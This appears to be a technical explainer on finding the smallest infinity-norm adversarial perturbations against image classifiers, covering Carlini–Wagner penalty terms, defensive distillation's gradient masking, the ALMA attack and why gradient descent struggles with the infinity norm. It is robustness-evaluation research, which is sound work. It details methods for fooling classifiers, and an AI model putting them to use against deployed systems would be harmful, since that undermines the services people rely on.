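# Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation in the infinity norm with penalty terms that gradient descent can use

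## Adversarial examples and the search for the smallest one

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a model labels a photograph correctly, then labels it as something else after a change that most viewers would miss. Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013, and much of the work since then has tried to measure how easily a given model fails. The most direct measure is the size of the smallest change that causes a failure.

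Finding that change is an optimisation problem, and the answer depends on how we measure size. One popular measure is the largest change to any single input value. Ordinary gradient descent handles this measure badly, so Carlini and Wagner (2016) proposed a penalty term in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

### Classifiers and attacks

A classifier assigns an input x to one of a fixed set of classes. For a colour image, x lists the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel as numbers from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 values. ImageNet, the usual larger test set, has 1,000 classes and much bigger images.

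A neural network turns these values into one raw score per class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The rescaling keeps the order, so the network's answer is the class with the largest logit.

The perturbation δ is the change an attacker adds to x, so the network receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer on x + δ, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. They regarded an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate version of attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. That procedure takes nine searches with ten classes. With a thousand classes it takes a lot of computation, so on ImageNet they sampled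 100 target classes instead.

The methods that follow all assume white-box access, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can then use backpropagation to compute the gradient of any logit with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the logit changes as each of the 3,072 input values increases. Carlini and Wagner defended the assumption by pointing out that an attacker without such access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the original network. Developers testing their own model already have white-box access.

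### Measuring a perturbation

The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line length: square each coordinate, add the squares, take the root. The infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. For δ = (0.02, −0.06, 0.03):

‖δ‖₂ = √(0.0004 + 0.0036 + 0.0009) = 0.07

‖δ‖∞ = max(0.02, 0.06, 0.03) = 0.06

Raising the first and third coordinates to 0.06 increases the 2-norm to about 0.10 but leaves the infinity norm at 0.06. Once one coordinate has moved by some amount, every other coordinate can move just as far without increasing the infinity norm.

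Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. An infinity-norm limit of 8/255, about 0.031, allows every colour value in the picture to change at the same time by up to eight steps in either direction. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the full eight steps, the 2-norm of the change is about 1.74.

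The early argument for the infinity norm was based on the precision of stored images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that a classifier should not distinguish two inputs when every difference between them is smaller than the precision of the sensor or file format. For 8-bit images that threshold is 1/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models trained to resist attacks, now uses much larger limits, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard's infinity-norm list and 20 on its 2-norm list. Researchers now use the infinity norm largely by convention, and Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, complain that researchers default to a few standard norms without examining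 the choice.

The infinity norm is a rough stand-in for human perception. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs and asked whether each had been altered. People did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255 but spotted more than 80% of the altered pictures at 8/255. The participants had first seen examples of what to look for, so the figure probably overstates what a casual viewer would notice.

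In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their most robust model got wrong under attack at 8/255. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In some of those, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the model. Three labellers from one laboratory are a small panel, but the result undercuts the assumption that a change within 8/255 never changes the correct label.

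The infinity norm can also be large when the visual difference is small. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) scored its 8/255 perturbations with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which 0 means identical, and reports a mean of 0.067, against 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. Yet a crop like that can shift individual values near a sharp edge by far more than 8/255. The main reason to keep the infinity norm is that it provides a limit that anyone can state exactly and check.

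### Two problems

The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest perturbation that works. For an input x with correct class y:

minimise ‖δ‖∞

subject to: the network's answer on x + δ is not y, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form for several norms.

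In the fixed-budget problem the tester picks a limit ε beforehand and asks whether any perturbation within it works:

maximise the network's loss on (x + δ, y)

subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and it is often the same one its developers minimised in training. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two problems as different ways of trading off a small perturbation against a confident error.

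The fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems are quite different for the optimiser, though. With a fixed budget, the norm only defines a box around x, which is easy to enforce by clipping each coordinate of the perturbation to [−ε, ε], so the optimiser doesn't need the norm's gradient. In the minimum-norm problem, the norm is the objective, so its gradient matters.

### The robustness curve

Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is harder than finding one within a fixed budget, but it gives more information. A model's accuracy under the best possible attack of size ε is the share of test images whose smallest adversarial perturbation is larger than ε, counting the perturbation as zero for images the model already gets wrong. Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve with one run per image, whereas a fixed-budget attack has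 to be run again for each new ε.

Redgrave and Czajka measured five points on such curves for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy normally and another on adversarial examples, then attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Limit ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.67% | 74.39% |
| 1/255 | 39.15% | 68.33% |
| 2/255 | 6.46% | 62.14% |
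| 4/255 | 0.04% | 49.59% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 28.40% |

The curves cross somewhere below 1/255. A tester who looked only at 8/255 would record zero for both the ordinary network and one that resisted attacks up to 7/255. Scionis and colleagues also found that all ten of their ImageNet models move at least two places in the ranking when ε moves away from the leaderboard's value.

### Why attacks give only upper bounds

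Any distance that an attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.02 that fools the network, the smallest one could still be 0.01, and the attack's output would not reveal this. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true curve, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

The upper bound an attack gives can be far above the true minimum. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared their attack with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average distance found by the fast gradient sign method was about five times DeepFool's. Some of that gap arises because they measured both attacks in the 2-norm, while the fast gradient sign method is designed for the infinity norm. But DeepFool's distances are also upper bounds, and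 they say the attack is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller perturbation works, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much harder to get in practice. For many networks, the exact minimum can be found in principle. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. One could solve the problem in every region and keep the smallest result. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes this method but dismisses it as infeasible because there are far too many regions. Cinà and colleagues instead run many attacks on each image and use the smallest perturbation that any of them finds as the best available estimate.

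### The linear case

Within a single linear region, ignoring its edges, the problem has an exact solution that fits on one line. Let m be the original class's lead over one rival class, that is, the difference between their logits. In a linear classifier, a perturbation δ lowers this lead by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

where w is a fixed vector of weights. The rival draws level when w·δ = m, and the slightest push beyond that changes the answer.

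If no coordinate of δ exceeds r in absolute value, then the i-th term of the sum is at most r|w_i|, and the whole sum is at most r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). To reach m, then, r must be at least

r = m / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

With this r, the perturbation δ = r · sign(w) moves every coordinate by r, up where w_i is positive and down where it is negative. It reaches exactly m, and no smaller perturbation can reach m.

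If w = (3, 1) and m = 2, then r = 2/4 and the smallest infinity-norm perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the lead by 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. The smallest 2-norm perturbation points along w and equals m·w divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 2 × (3, 1)/10 = (0.6, 0.2). It also lowers the lead by 2, and its 2-norm is smaller, at 0.63 against 0.71, but its largest entry is 0.6, which is 20% more than necessary. The 2-norm solution puts most of the change on the coordinate with the larger weight, whereas the infinity norm depends only on the largest entry, so raising the second coordinate to the level of the first does not increase it. An attack that minimises the 2-norm will therefore generally miss the infinity-norm minimum, even on a problem this simple.

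With several rival classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each and take the smallest. The closest rival may not be the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 and a third class trails by 3, with w = (4, −4) for the third class. The distance to the third class is 3/8 = 0.375, which is smaller than the distance to the runner-up.

The formula also leaves out the limits on pixel values. If the input in the first example is (0.6, 0.1), adding (0.5, 0.5) would push the first value to 1.1, above the maximum of 1. The first value can rise by only 0.4, so the second has to rise by 0.8 to make up the difference, and the minimum goes from 0.5 to 0.8.

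The sum of weights in the denominator also explains why such small changes can have such a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the combined effect of many tiny changes grows with the number of input values, while the infinity norm stays the same. Suppose the weights of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 average just 0.02 in absolute value. Over 3,072 values they add up to about 61, so r ≈ 0.033, close to 8/255, is enough to erase a lead of 2. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of the weights raised the error rate to 99%.

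For a deep network, the negative gradient of the lead can replace w, but it changes as the image changes. The formula therefore gives only a first estimate and a first direction, and the rest of the search must proceed in steps. Gradient descent is the natural method for this, but it cannot use the misclassification condition directly because a yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient.

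## Turning misclassification into a term that gradient descent can lower

A classifier's label is constant around almost every input. For example, changing one pixel of a cat picture by a thousandth leaves the label as "cat". The label's derivative is therefore zero right up to the boundary between classes, where the label changes abruptly. To use gradient descent, an attacker needs a quantity that decreases smoothly as the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's.

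Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the network's own training loss. For a target class t they minimised

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

while keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. Their loss was the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to t. It is large when the network thinks t unlikely and approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and repeated the run for different values of c. It produced a close adversarial example for every image they tried. They describe a search for the smallest workable c, which looks like a slip: here c multiplies the distance, so the closest example comes from the largest c that still succeeds.

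Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The misclassification term f must be zero or less exactly when the network classifies the perturbed input as the target class t. Increasing c, the weight on f, puts more emphasis on misclassification and less on keeping the perturbation small.

### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. They ran 1,000 instances, trying 20 values of c for each instance and running 10,000 steps of Adam (a form of gradient descent with momentum and adaptive step sizes) at each value.

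In the table, F_t is the target's probability, F_o is the highest probability among the other classes, and Z_t and Z_o are the corresponding logits. The function (u)⁺ is u when u is positive and zero otherwise, and softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of it. The results are for randomly chosen target classes.

| Term | Formula | Mean distance (successes only) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
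| f1 | cross-entropy for t, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | (F_o − F_t)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(F_o − F_t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | a logarithm of F_t | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | (Z_o − Z_t)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(Z_o − Z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The logit difference, f6, did best among the terms that always succeeded, with f7 and f5 close behind. The 3.22 for f2 looks better only because it leaves out the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder ones. When Carlini and Wagner counted only the hardest target class for each image, f2, f3 and f4 succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

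Carlini and Wagner report a factor of three between the best and worst terms and call cross-entropy the worst, but their results don't support that ranking. Cross-entropy never failed, and its distances were only about 25% longer than f6's. The large gaps are between f6 and the probability-based terms. Under a different method for keeping pixels valid, f2 averaged 15.06 and f6 averaged 3.41. These figures may also be squared distances, since they are close to the squares of what Carlini and Wagner report for their finished attack on MNIST. If so, cross-entropy's distances were only about 12% longer than f6's.

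Two of the printed formulas can't be right. The one for f1 has a minus sign in front of the loss, so minimizing it would drive the image away from the target. The one for f5 is −log(2F_t − 2), which takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, since a probability never exceeds 1. The obvious corrections are to flip the sign in f1 and to read f5 as −log(2F_t). The corrected functions would differ only by a constant, so they would have the same gradient, but the reported results for f1 and f5 differ. It is therefore unclear what the program ran for at least one of them. The formula for f6, which Carlini and Wagner adopted, has no such problem.

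### Why probabilities make a poor guide

Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The softmax turns this nearly linear change into an S-shaped curve that is very flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

The slopes are easy to calculate with two classes. Let m be the original class's logit minus the target's. Then F_t = 1/(1 + eᵐ), and the table gives the rate at which each quantity changes as m falls.

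| Lead m | Logit difference | Target's probability | Cross-entropy for the target | Cross-entropy for the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.9999992 | 0.0000008 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose f depends on the target's probability, as f4 does. The search can leave the original image only if c times the slope of f exceeds the slope of the distance, so c must be around a million. (With the squared 2-norm, whose slope is zero at the start, a smaller c gets the search moving, but it stalls almost at once.) Near the boundary, the slope of f is 300,000 times larger. With the same c, the distance then has almost no effect, and the search moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest. No fixed c works well both at the original image and near the boundary. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c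 for f4 was 10⁶. The logit difference has the same slope throughout, so one moderate c can work for the whole search.

They offer the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it holds only for the cross-entropy of the original class, which an untargeted attack tries to raise and which does start out flat. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) observed in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that it begins very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to pick a step size. It also has no upper limit, so it can dominate the distance term.

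A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class, which is steep at the start. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) gives its gradient as a sum over the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient is therefore at its largest while a rival has nearly all the probability, and it shrinks only as the target's probability grows. With two classes, this cross-entropy equals f7 apart from a constant, and f7 did almost as well as f6. Saturation explains the failures of f2, f3 and f4 well, but it probably doesn't explain the longer distances of f1.

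### How saturation hid a weak defence

The same flatness made defensive distillation look far stronger than it was. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced this defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, and a high T makes the probabilities more even. They trained a network at a high T and recorded its probabilities on the training images. They then trained a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same T. They set T back to 1 to classify new images.

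With T = 100, the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The mean gradient was also below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother around its inputs.

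Carlini and Wagner found that distillation stops some attacks because it makes the logits very large. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At T = 1 the logits are no longer divided, so the wrong classes get probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to zero. The gradient of the probabilities also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it can't make progress, even though adversarial examples are still nearby.

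A short earlier note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), modified the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax and making two smaller changes. On a distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels.

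The attack based on f6 doesn't need the division. It succeeded on every distilled network tested, and the mean distance on MNIST had almost no correlation with the temperature T (−0.05) for T from 1 to 100. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" concludes that distillation adds almost no robustness. The MNIST results, where the average 2-norm distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2, support this better than the CIFAR-10 results, where it rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Both CIFAR-10 distances are tiny, but nearly doubling the distance is still some gain in robustness.

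Rescaling the logits does not fix every attack. Carlini and Wagner report that the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after this rescaling, and they could not explain why. Using logits is not enough either. One version of the few-pixel attack already used them, but it failed because it gave every logit the same importance, including those of classes the network had no chance of predicting.

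*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and links this to gradient masking, in which a defence degrades the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The problem recurred in a CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein attacked in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The model's cross-entropy gradient vanished for almost every input value, and dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement of its robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a later defence for which multiplying the logits by 10, instead of dividing them, strengthened the gradient. In both cases the rescaling left the model's answers unchanged because it preserved the order of the logits.

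### From a formula to valid images

For their finished 2-norm attack, Carlini and Wagner changed f6 slightly:

f(x + δ) = max(Z_o − Z_t, −κ)

κ is a confidence margin. With κ = 0, the term stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest of the others, and after that only the distance term matters. With κ = 20, the term keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 higher than any other. This makes the perturbation larger, so a search for the smallest one should use κ = 0, as Carlini and Wagner did.

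A larger κ is useful for attacking a network through a substitute. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data and tested adversarial examples made for one on the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second model was distilled, reaching that rate required κ = 40. κ is measured in logits, so the same value can mean very different levels of confidence on different networks.

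The search also has to keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways:

- Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips any value that has left the range. This can confuse optimisers with momentum, since the clipping changes their position behind their back.
- Clipping inside f lets the variables go anywhere but shows the network only the clipped image. If a variable drifts well past 1, small changes to it no longer affect the network, its gradient through f is zero, and it can get stuck there.
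- A change of variables replaces each pixel value with x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1), and the search runs over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel.

Carlini and Wagner chose the third method, the tanh version, for the attack. For f6 with random targets, it gave a mean distance of 3.47, against 4.11 for clipping inside f and 3.41 for projection. Projection did slightly better even with Adam, which has momentum. The tanh version also flattens near the ends of the pixel range. A pixel at 0.5 moves by half of any small change in w, but a pixel at 0.99 moves by only about a fiftieth of it. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range by a tiny amount.

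Finally, the attack rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, so that an image file can store it. This rarely matters for a change of 0.1, which is about 25 steps of 1/255. But a minimum-norm attack may move a value by only one or two steps, and a rounding error of up to half a step can undo the misclassification. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the image was misclassified again, and this repair never failed. They counted an attack as successful only if the network still misclassified the rounded image.

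### Choosing the weight

On MNIST with f6, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the distances grew. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that succeeds. In their tests, this gave a distance that was 70% of the time within 5% of the shortest the same attack found with any c, and 98% of the time within 30%. That shortest distance may not be the true minimum.

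To find that c, they use a modified binary search: after a success the program tries a smaller c, and after a failure a larger one. A common setting, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also adopts, is nine search steps starting from c = 0.001. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a doubling step and gives up once c passes a ceiling. (For the infinity norm, Carlini and Wagner simply double c from a very low value until the attack succeeds.)

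Each image needs its own search because the right c varies so much. In Rony and colleagues' 2018 experiments on MNIST, the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and adversarially trained models often needed higher values. With the repeated runs this requires, attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours, while Rony and colleagues' own 2-norm attack, which has no c to tune, took less than 10 minutes. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions fixing c to save time, but given that range, a fixed value will suit few images. Most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the whole search to fit into the 2,000 passes through the model used in their benchmark.

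### Does a right value of c always exist?

Carlini and Wagner state that the penalised problem is equivalent to the original one, meaning that for some c the two have the same optimal solution. Szegedy and colleagues had been more careful, noting that their penalty method is exact for convex losses but that neural networks are not convex in general.

A toy example shows what can go wrong. Take an input with a single value, let δ lie between 0 and 1, and let the original class's lead be 1 − 4δ². The lead reaches zero at δ = 0.5, so that is the smallest adversarial perturbation. Now use the lead itself as f, without cutting it off at zero. This meets Carlini and Wagner's definition, and the objective is

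δ + c(1 − 4δ²)

This curve bends downwards everywhere, so its lowest point is at one end. For c below ¼ the minimum is at δ = 0, where the attack fails. For c above ¼ it is at δ = 1, twice as far as necessary. No c gives δ = 0.5. So the statement is not true of every f that fits the definition. The same can happen with f1, f3 and f7, which all go below zero once the input is classified as the target.

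The statement is much closer to true for f6. Cutting the term off at zero removes the reward for overshooting, and in the example the objective is lowest at exactly 0.5 for any c above ½. The same holds for ReLU networks in general, because their logits are piecewise linear. The lead therefore can't level off gradually as it approaches zero, and a large enough c makes the penalty for any shortfall greater than the distance it saves.

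But this describes the lowest point of the objective, which gradient descent may not reach. In the example, the lead is flat at δ = 0 while the distance rises at a rate of 1, so gradient descent stays at zero however large c is. Once c is large enough for f6, increasing it further should in theory leave the solution unchanged, but on MNIST the distances grew when c went above 1, so the optimiser must have been stopping at worse points. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the first few steps, which follow whatever direction lowers f fastest when c is large. To reduce the risk, they also start the search from several random points near the image.

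### Adjusting the weight during the run

The search over c restarts the optimisation for each new value. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) replaced this search with a weight that changes at every step of a single run, in an attack they call ALMA. The idea comes from augmented Lagrangian methods, a standard family of techniques for constrained optimisation. These methods raise the weight while the solution violates the constraint and lower it once the constraint is satisfied.

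ALMA also has a different misclassification term. The logit difference avoids saturation, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, as Croce and Hein had pointed out. Rony and colleagues adapted a ratio from Croce and Hein:

d = (Z_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here y is the correct class. If its logit is 5 and the next two are 3 and 1, then d = 2/4 = 0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change d. The ratio is negative only when the network gets the image wrong.

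At each step the program lowers the distance plus a penalty P(d), which depends on a multiplier μ and a second parameter ρ:

P(d) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0

P(d) = μd / (1 − ρd) if d < 0

The multiplier does the job of c. Its new value is a blend of the old value and the slope of the penalty at the current d:

new μ = α · μ + (1 − α) · P′(d)

Both μ and ρ start at 1, and α is 0.9 for runs of 1,000 steps. If the image is still correctly classified with d = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to 1.11. If the image is misclassified with d = −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94, so the distance term has more relative weight and pulls the image back towards the original. Every ten steps, if the program has found no adversarial example yet and d has not dropped by at least 5%, it multiplies ρ by 1.2, which makes the penalty steeper.

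Without blending, μ repeatedly jumps to high values, and each jump moves the image further from the original. On one MNIST image, Rony and colleagues got a final 2-norm distance of 2.13 without blending and 1.71 with it.

The comparison below is between 1,000 steps of ALMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack run at nine values of c, with up to 1,000 steps for each value. The distances are median 2-norm distances, and all figures are geometric means over three or four models.

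| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner: distance, success | Forward passes | ALMA: distance, success | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | undefined, 40.19% | 8,643 | 1.61, 100% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.40, 100% | 7,976 | 0.38, 100% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | 0.57, 99.83% | 7,248 | 0.35, 100% | 1,000 |

The older attack's 40% success rate on MNIST is misleading because it is a geometric mean that one model lowers sharply. The attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of images for three of the four models and on 2.6% for the fourth, a network trained to have provable robustness. Ten times as many steps did not help on that model.

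ALMA's clearest advantage is that it needs only roughly an eighth of the passes. Other methods find perturbations of similar size, and in Cinà and colleagues' later benchmark ALMA makes the top five only for the 1-norm on ImageNet. The old method of restarting with new values of c still occasionally finds smaller perturbations than ALMA. It did so when Rony and colleagues measured distance on CIFAR-10 with LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference, but it used nearly seven times as many passes.

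Rony and colleagues built versions of ALMA for the 1-norm, the 2-norm, LPIPS, the CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula and the SSIM structural similarity score, but not for the infinity norm. ALMA sets the weight on misclassification automatically, but each step still follows the gradient of the distance, so the distance must have a useful gradient.

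## Why gradient descent fails on the infinity norm

With the infinity norm as the distance, the penalised objective becomes

minimise ‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ)

Carlini and Wagner tried gradient descent on the infinity norm before they designed their own penalty. They report "very poor results" but give no figures. The method fails because the gradient of the norm is zero in almost every coordinate.

### The gradient of a maximum

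For the same δ = (0.02, −0.06, 0.03), a small change to the first or third coordinate leaves the norm at 0.06, so both derivatives are zero. Changing the second coordinate from −0.06 to −0.061 raises the norm by 0.001, so its derivative is −1. The gradient is (0, −1, 0).

In general, the derivative of the infinity norm is the sign of the coordinate (+1 or −1) for the coordinate with the largest absolute value, and zero for all the others. The gradient of the 2-norm at the same point is about (0.29, −0.86, 0.43), so a gradient step on the 2-norm shrinks all three coordinates, while a step on the infinity norm shrinks only the one with the largest absolute value.

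When two coordinates tie for the largest absolute value, the norm has a kink and no gradient. Increasing either one's absolute value raises the norm, but decreasing only one leaves it unchanged. Optimisers then use a subgradient, which is any vector g for which the linear estimate ‖δ‖∞ + g·(δ′ − δ) never exceeds ‖δ′‖∞ for any δ′. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the full set of subgradients for the infinity norm. For nonzero δ, the entry for each tied coordinate is that coordinate's sign times a non-negative weight, the weights add up to 1, and all other entries are zero. At (0.5, 0.5), the subgradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point on the line segment between them. At δ = 0, they are all the vectors whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most 1.

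At the lowest point of the objective, the norm's subgradient must come from the middle of this set, because it has to cancel the gradient of c · f, which is non-zero in nearly every coordinate. So, ignoring pixel limits, nearly every coordinate must tie for the largest magnitude, and the subgradient's weights must be proportional to how strongly each coordinate affects f. In the earlier linear example with w = (3, 1) and a lead of 2, the smallest perturbation was (0.5, 0.5). The first coordinate lowers the lead three times as fast as the second, so the only subgradient that balances f there is (0.75, 0.25).

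### What a program returns at a tie

Software has to pick one subgradient. According to PyTorch's manual page for *torch.amax*, amax splits the gradient evenly among tied entries. PyTorch's max does the same when it runs over a whole array. When max runs along one dimension, it also returns the position of the largest entry, and that entry gets the entire gradient.

PyTorch's built-in infinity norm also splits the gradient evenly among tied entries. In the example in *Fix inf norm grad*, a change to PyTorch's code, three entries tie and each gets a gradient of 0.3333. Both cases follow PyTorch's general rule for a kink in a convex function, which is to use the shortest subgradient because moving against it gives the steepest descent. Other ways of computing the maximum give a corner of the set of subgradients. For example, Python's own max gives (1, 0) for a tied pair, as an answer in the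 forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* shows.

Neither choice is right for the linear example, which needs (0.75, 0.25). A program started exactly at the solution would step away from it.

The tie rule seldom matters in an attack because it applies only to exact ties. If one coordinate is 0.5 and another is 0.4999, all of these functions give the whole gradient to the larger one. The gradient of f differs from coordinate to coordinate, so gradient steps soon break any exact tie.

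### Two coordinates that swap places

Carlini and Wagner explain the failure with two coordinates, δ_i = 0.5 and δ_j = 0.5 − ε, where ε here is a small gap. The norm's gradient with respect to δ_j is zero, so the norm does not counteract any increase in δ_j from the f term, even though δ_j is already large. After the next step, δ_j may be slightly above 0.5 and δ_i slightly below it, a mirror image of the starting point. The search can keep crossing the line δ_i = δ_j without making progress.

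For example, suppose that c · f falls at a rate of 0.5 in each coordinate and the step size is 0.02. Starting from (0.50, 0.49), the total gradient is (1 − 0.5, −0.5), so the step lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by 0.01 each, giving (0.49, 0.50). The next step returns to (0.50, 0.49), and gradient descent alternates between these two points forever.

At exactly this value of c, lowering both coordinates together also gains nothing, because c · f would rise as fast as the norm fell. With a slightly smaller c, so that f pushes at 0.45, the coordinates still swap places but drift down by 0.001 per step, as fast as the evenly split subgradient would move them with the same step size. The even split would allow much larger steps, though, because the two coordinates would move down together, whereas a larger step with a corner just makes them swing further.

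In two dimensions, a smaller step can reduce the oscillation, which isn't severe enough to justify Carlini and Wagner's remark that progress becomes nearly impossible. The severe failure comes from having many coordinates.

### From two coordinates to 3,072

Suppose a perturbation already fools the network and has changed all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5. If f is the logit difference f6, f and its gradient are then zero, so only the norm determines the next step. With a step size of 0.01, each step moves one value from 0.50 to 0.49, and the maximum stays at 0.50 until all 3,072 values have moved. Lowering the maximum to 0.45 therefore takes 5 × 3,072 = 15,360 steps, whereas moving all the values together would take 5.

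A 299 × 299 colour image, the input size of the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, has 268,203 values.

| Way of lowering the maximum from 0.50 to 0.45 | Steps for 3,072 values | Steps for 268,203 values |
|---|---|---|
| One value at a time, by 0.01 | 15,360 | 1,341,015 |
| Exact tie, gradient split evenly, step size 0.01 | 15,360 | 1,341,015 |
| One value at a time, by 0.05 | 3,072 | 268,203 |
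| All values together, by 0.01 | 5 | 5 |

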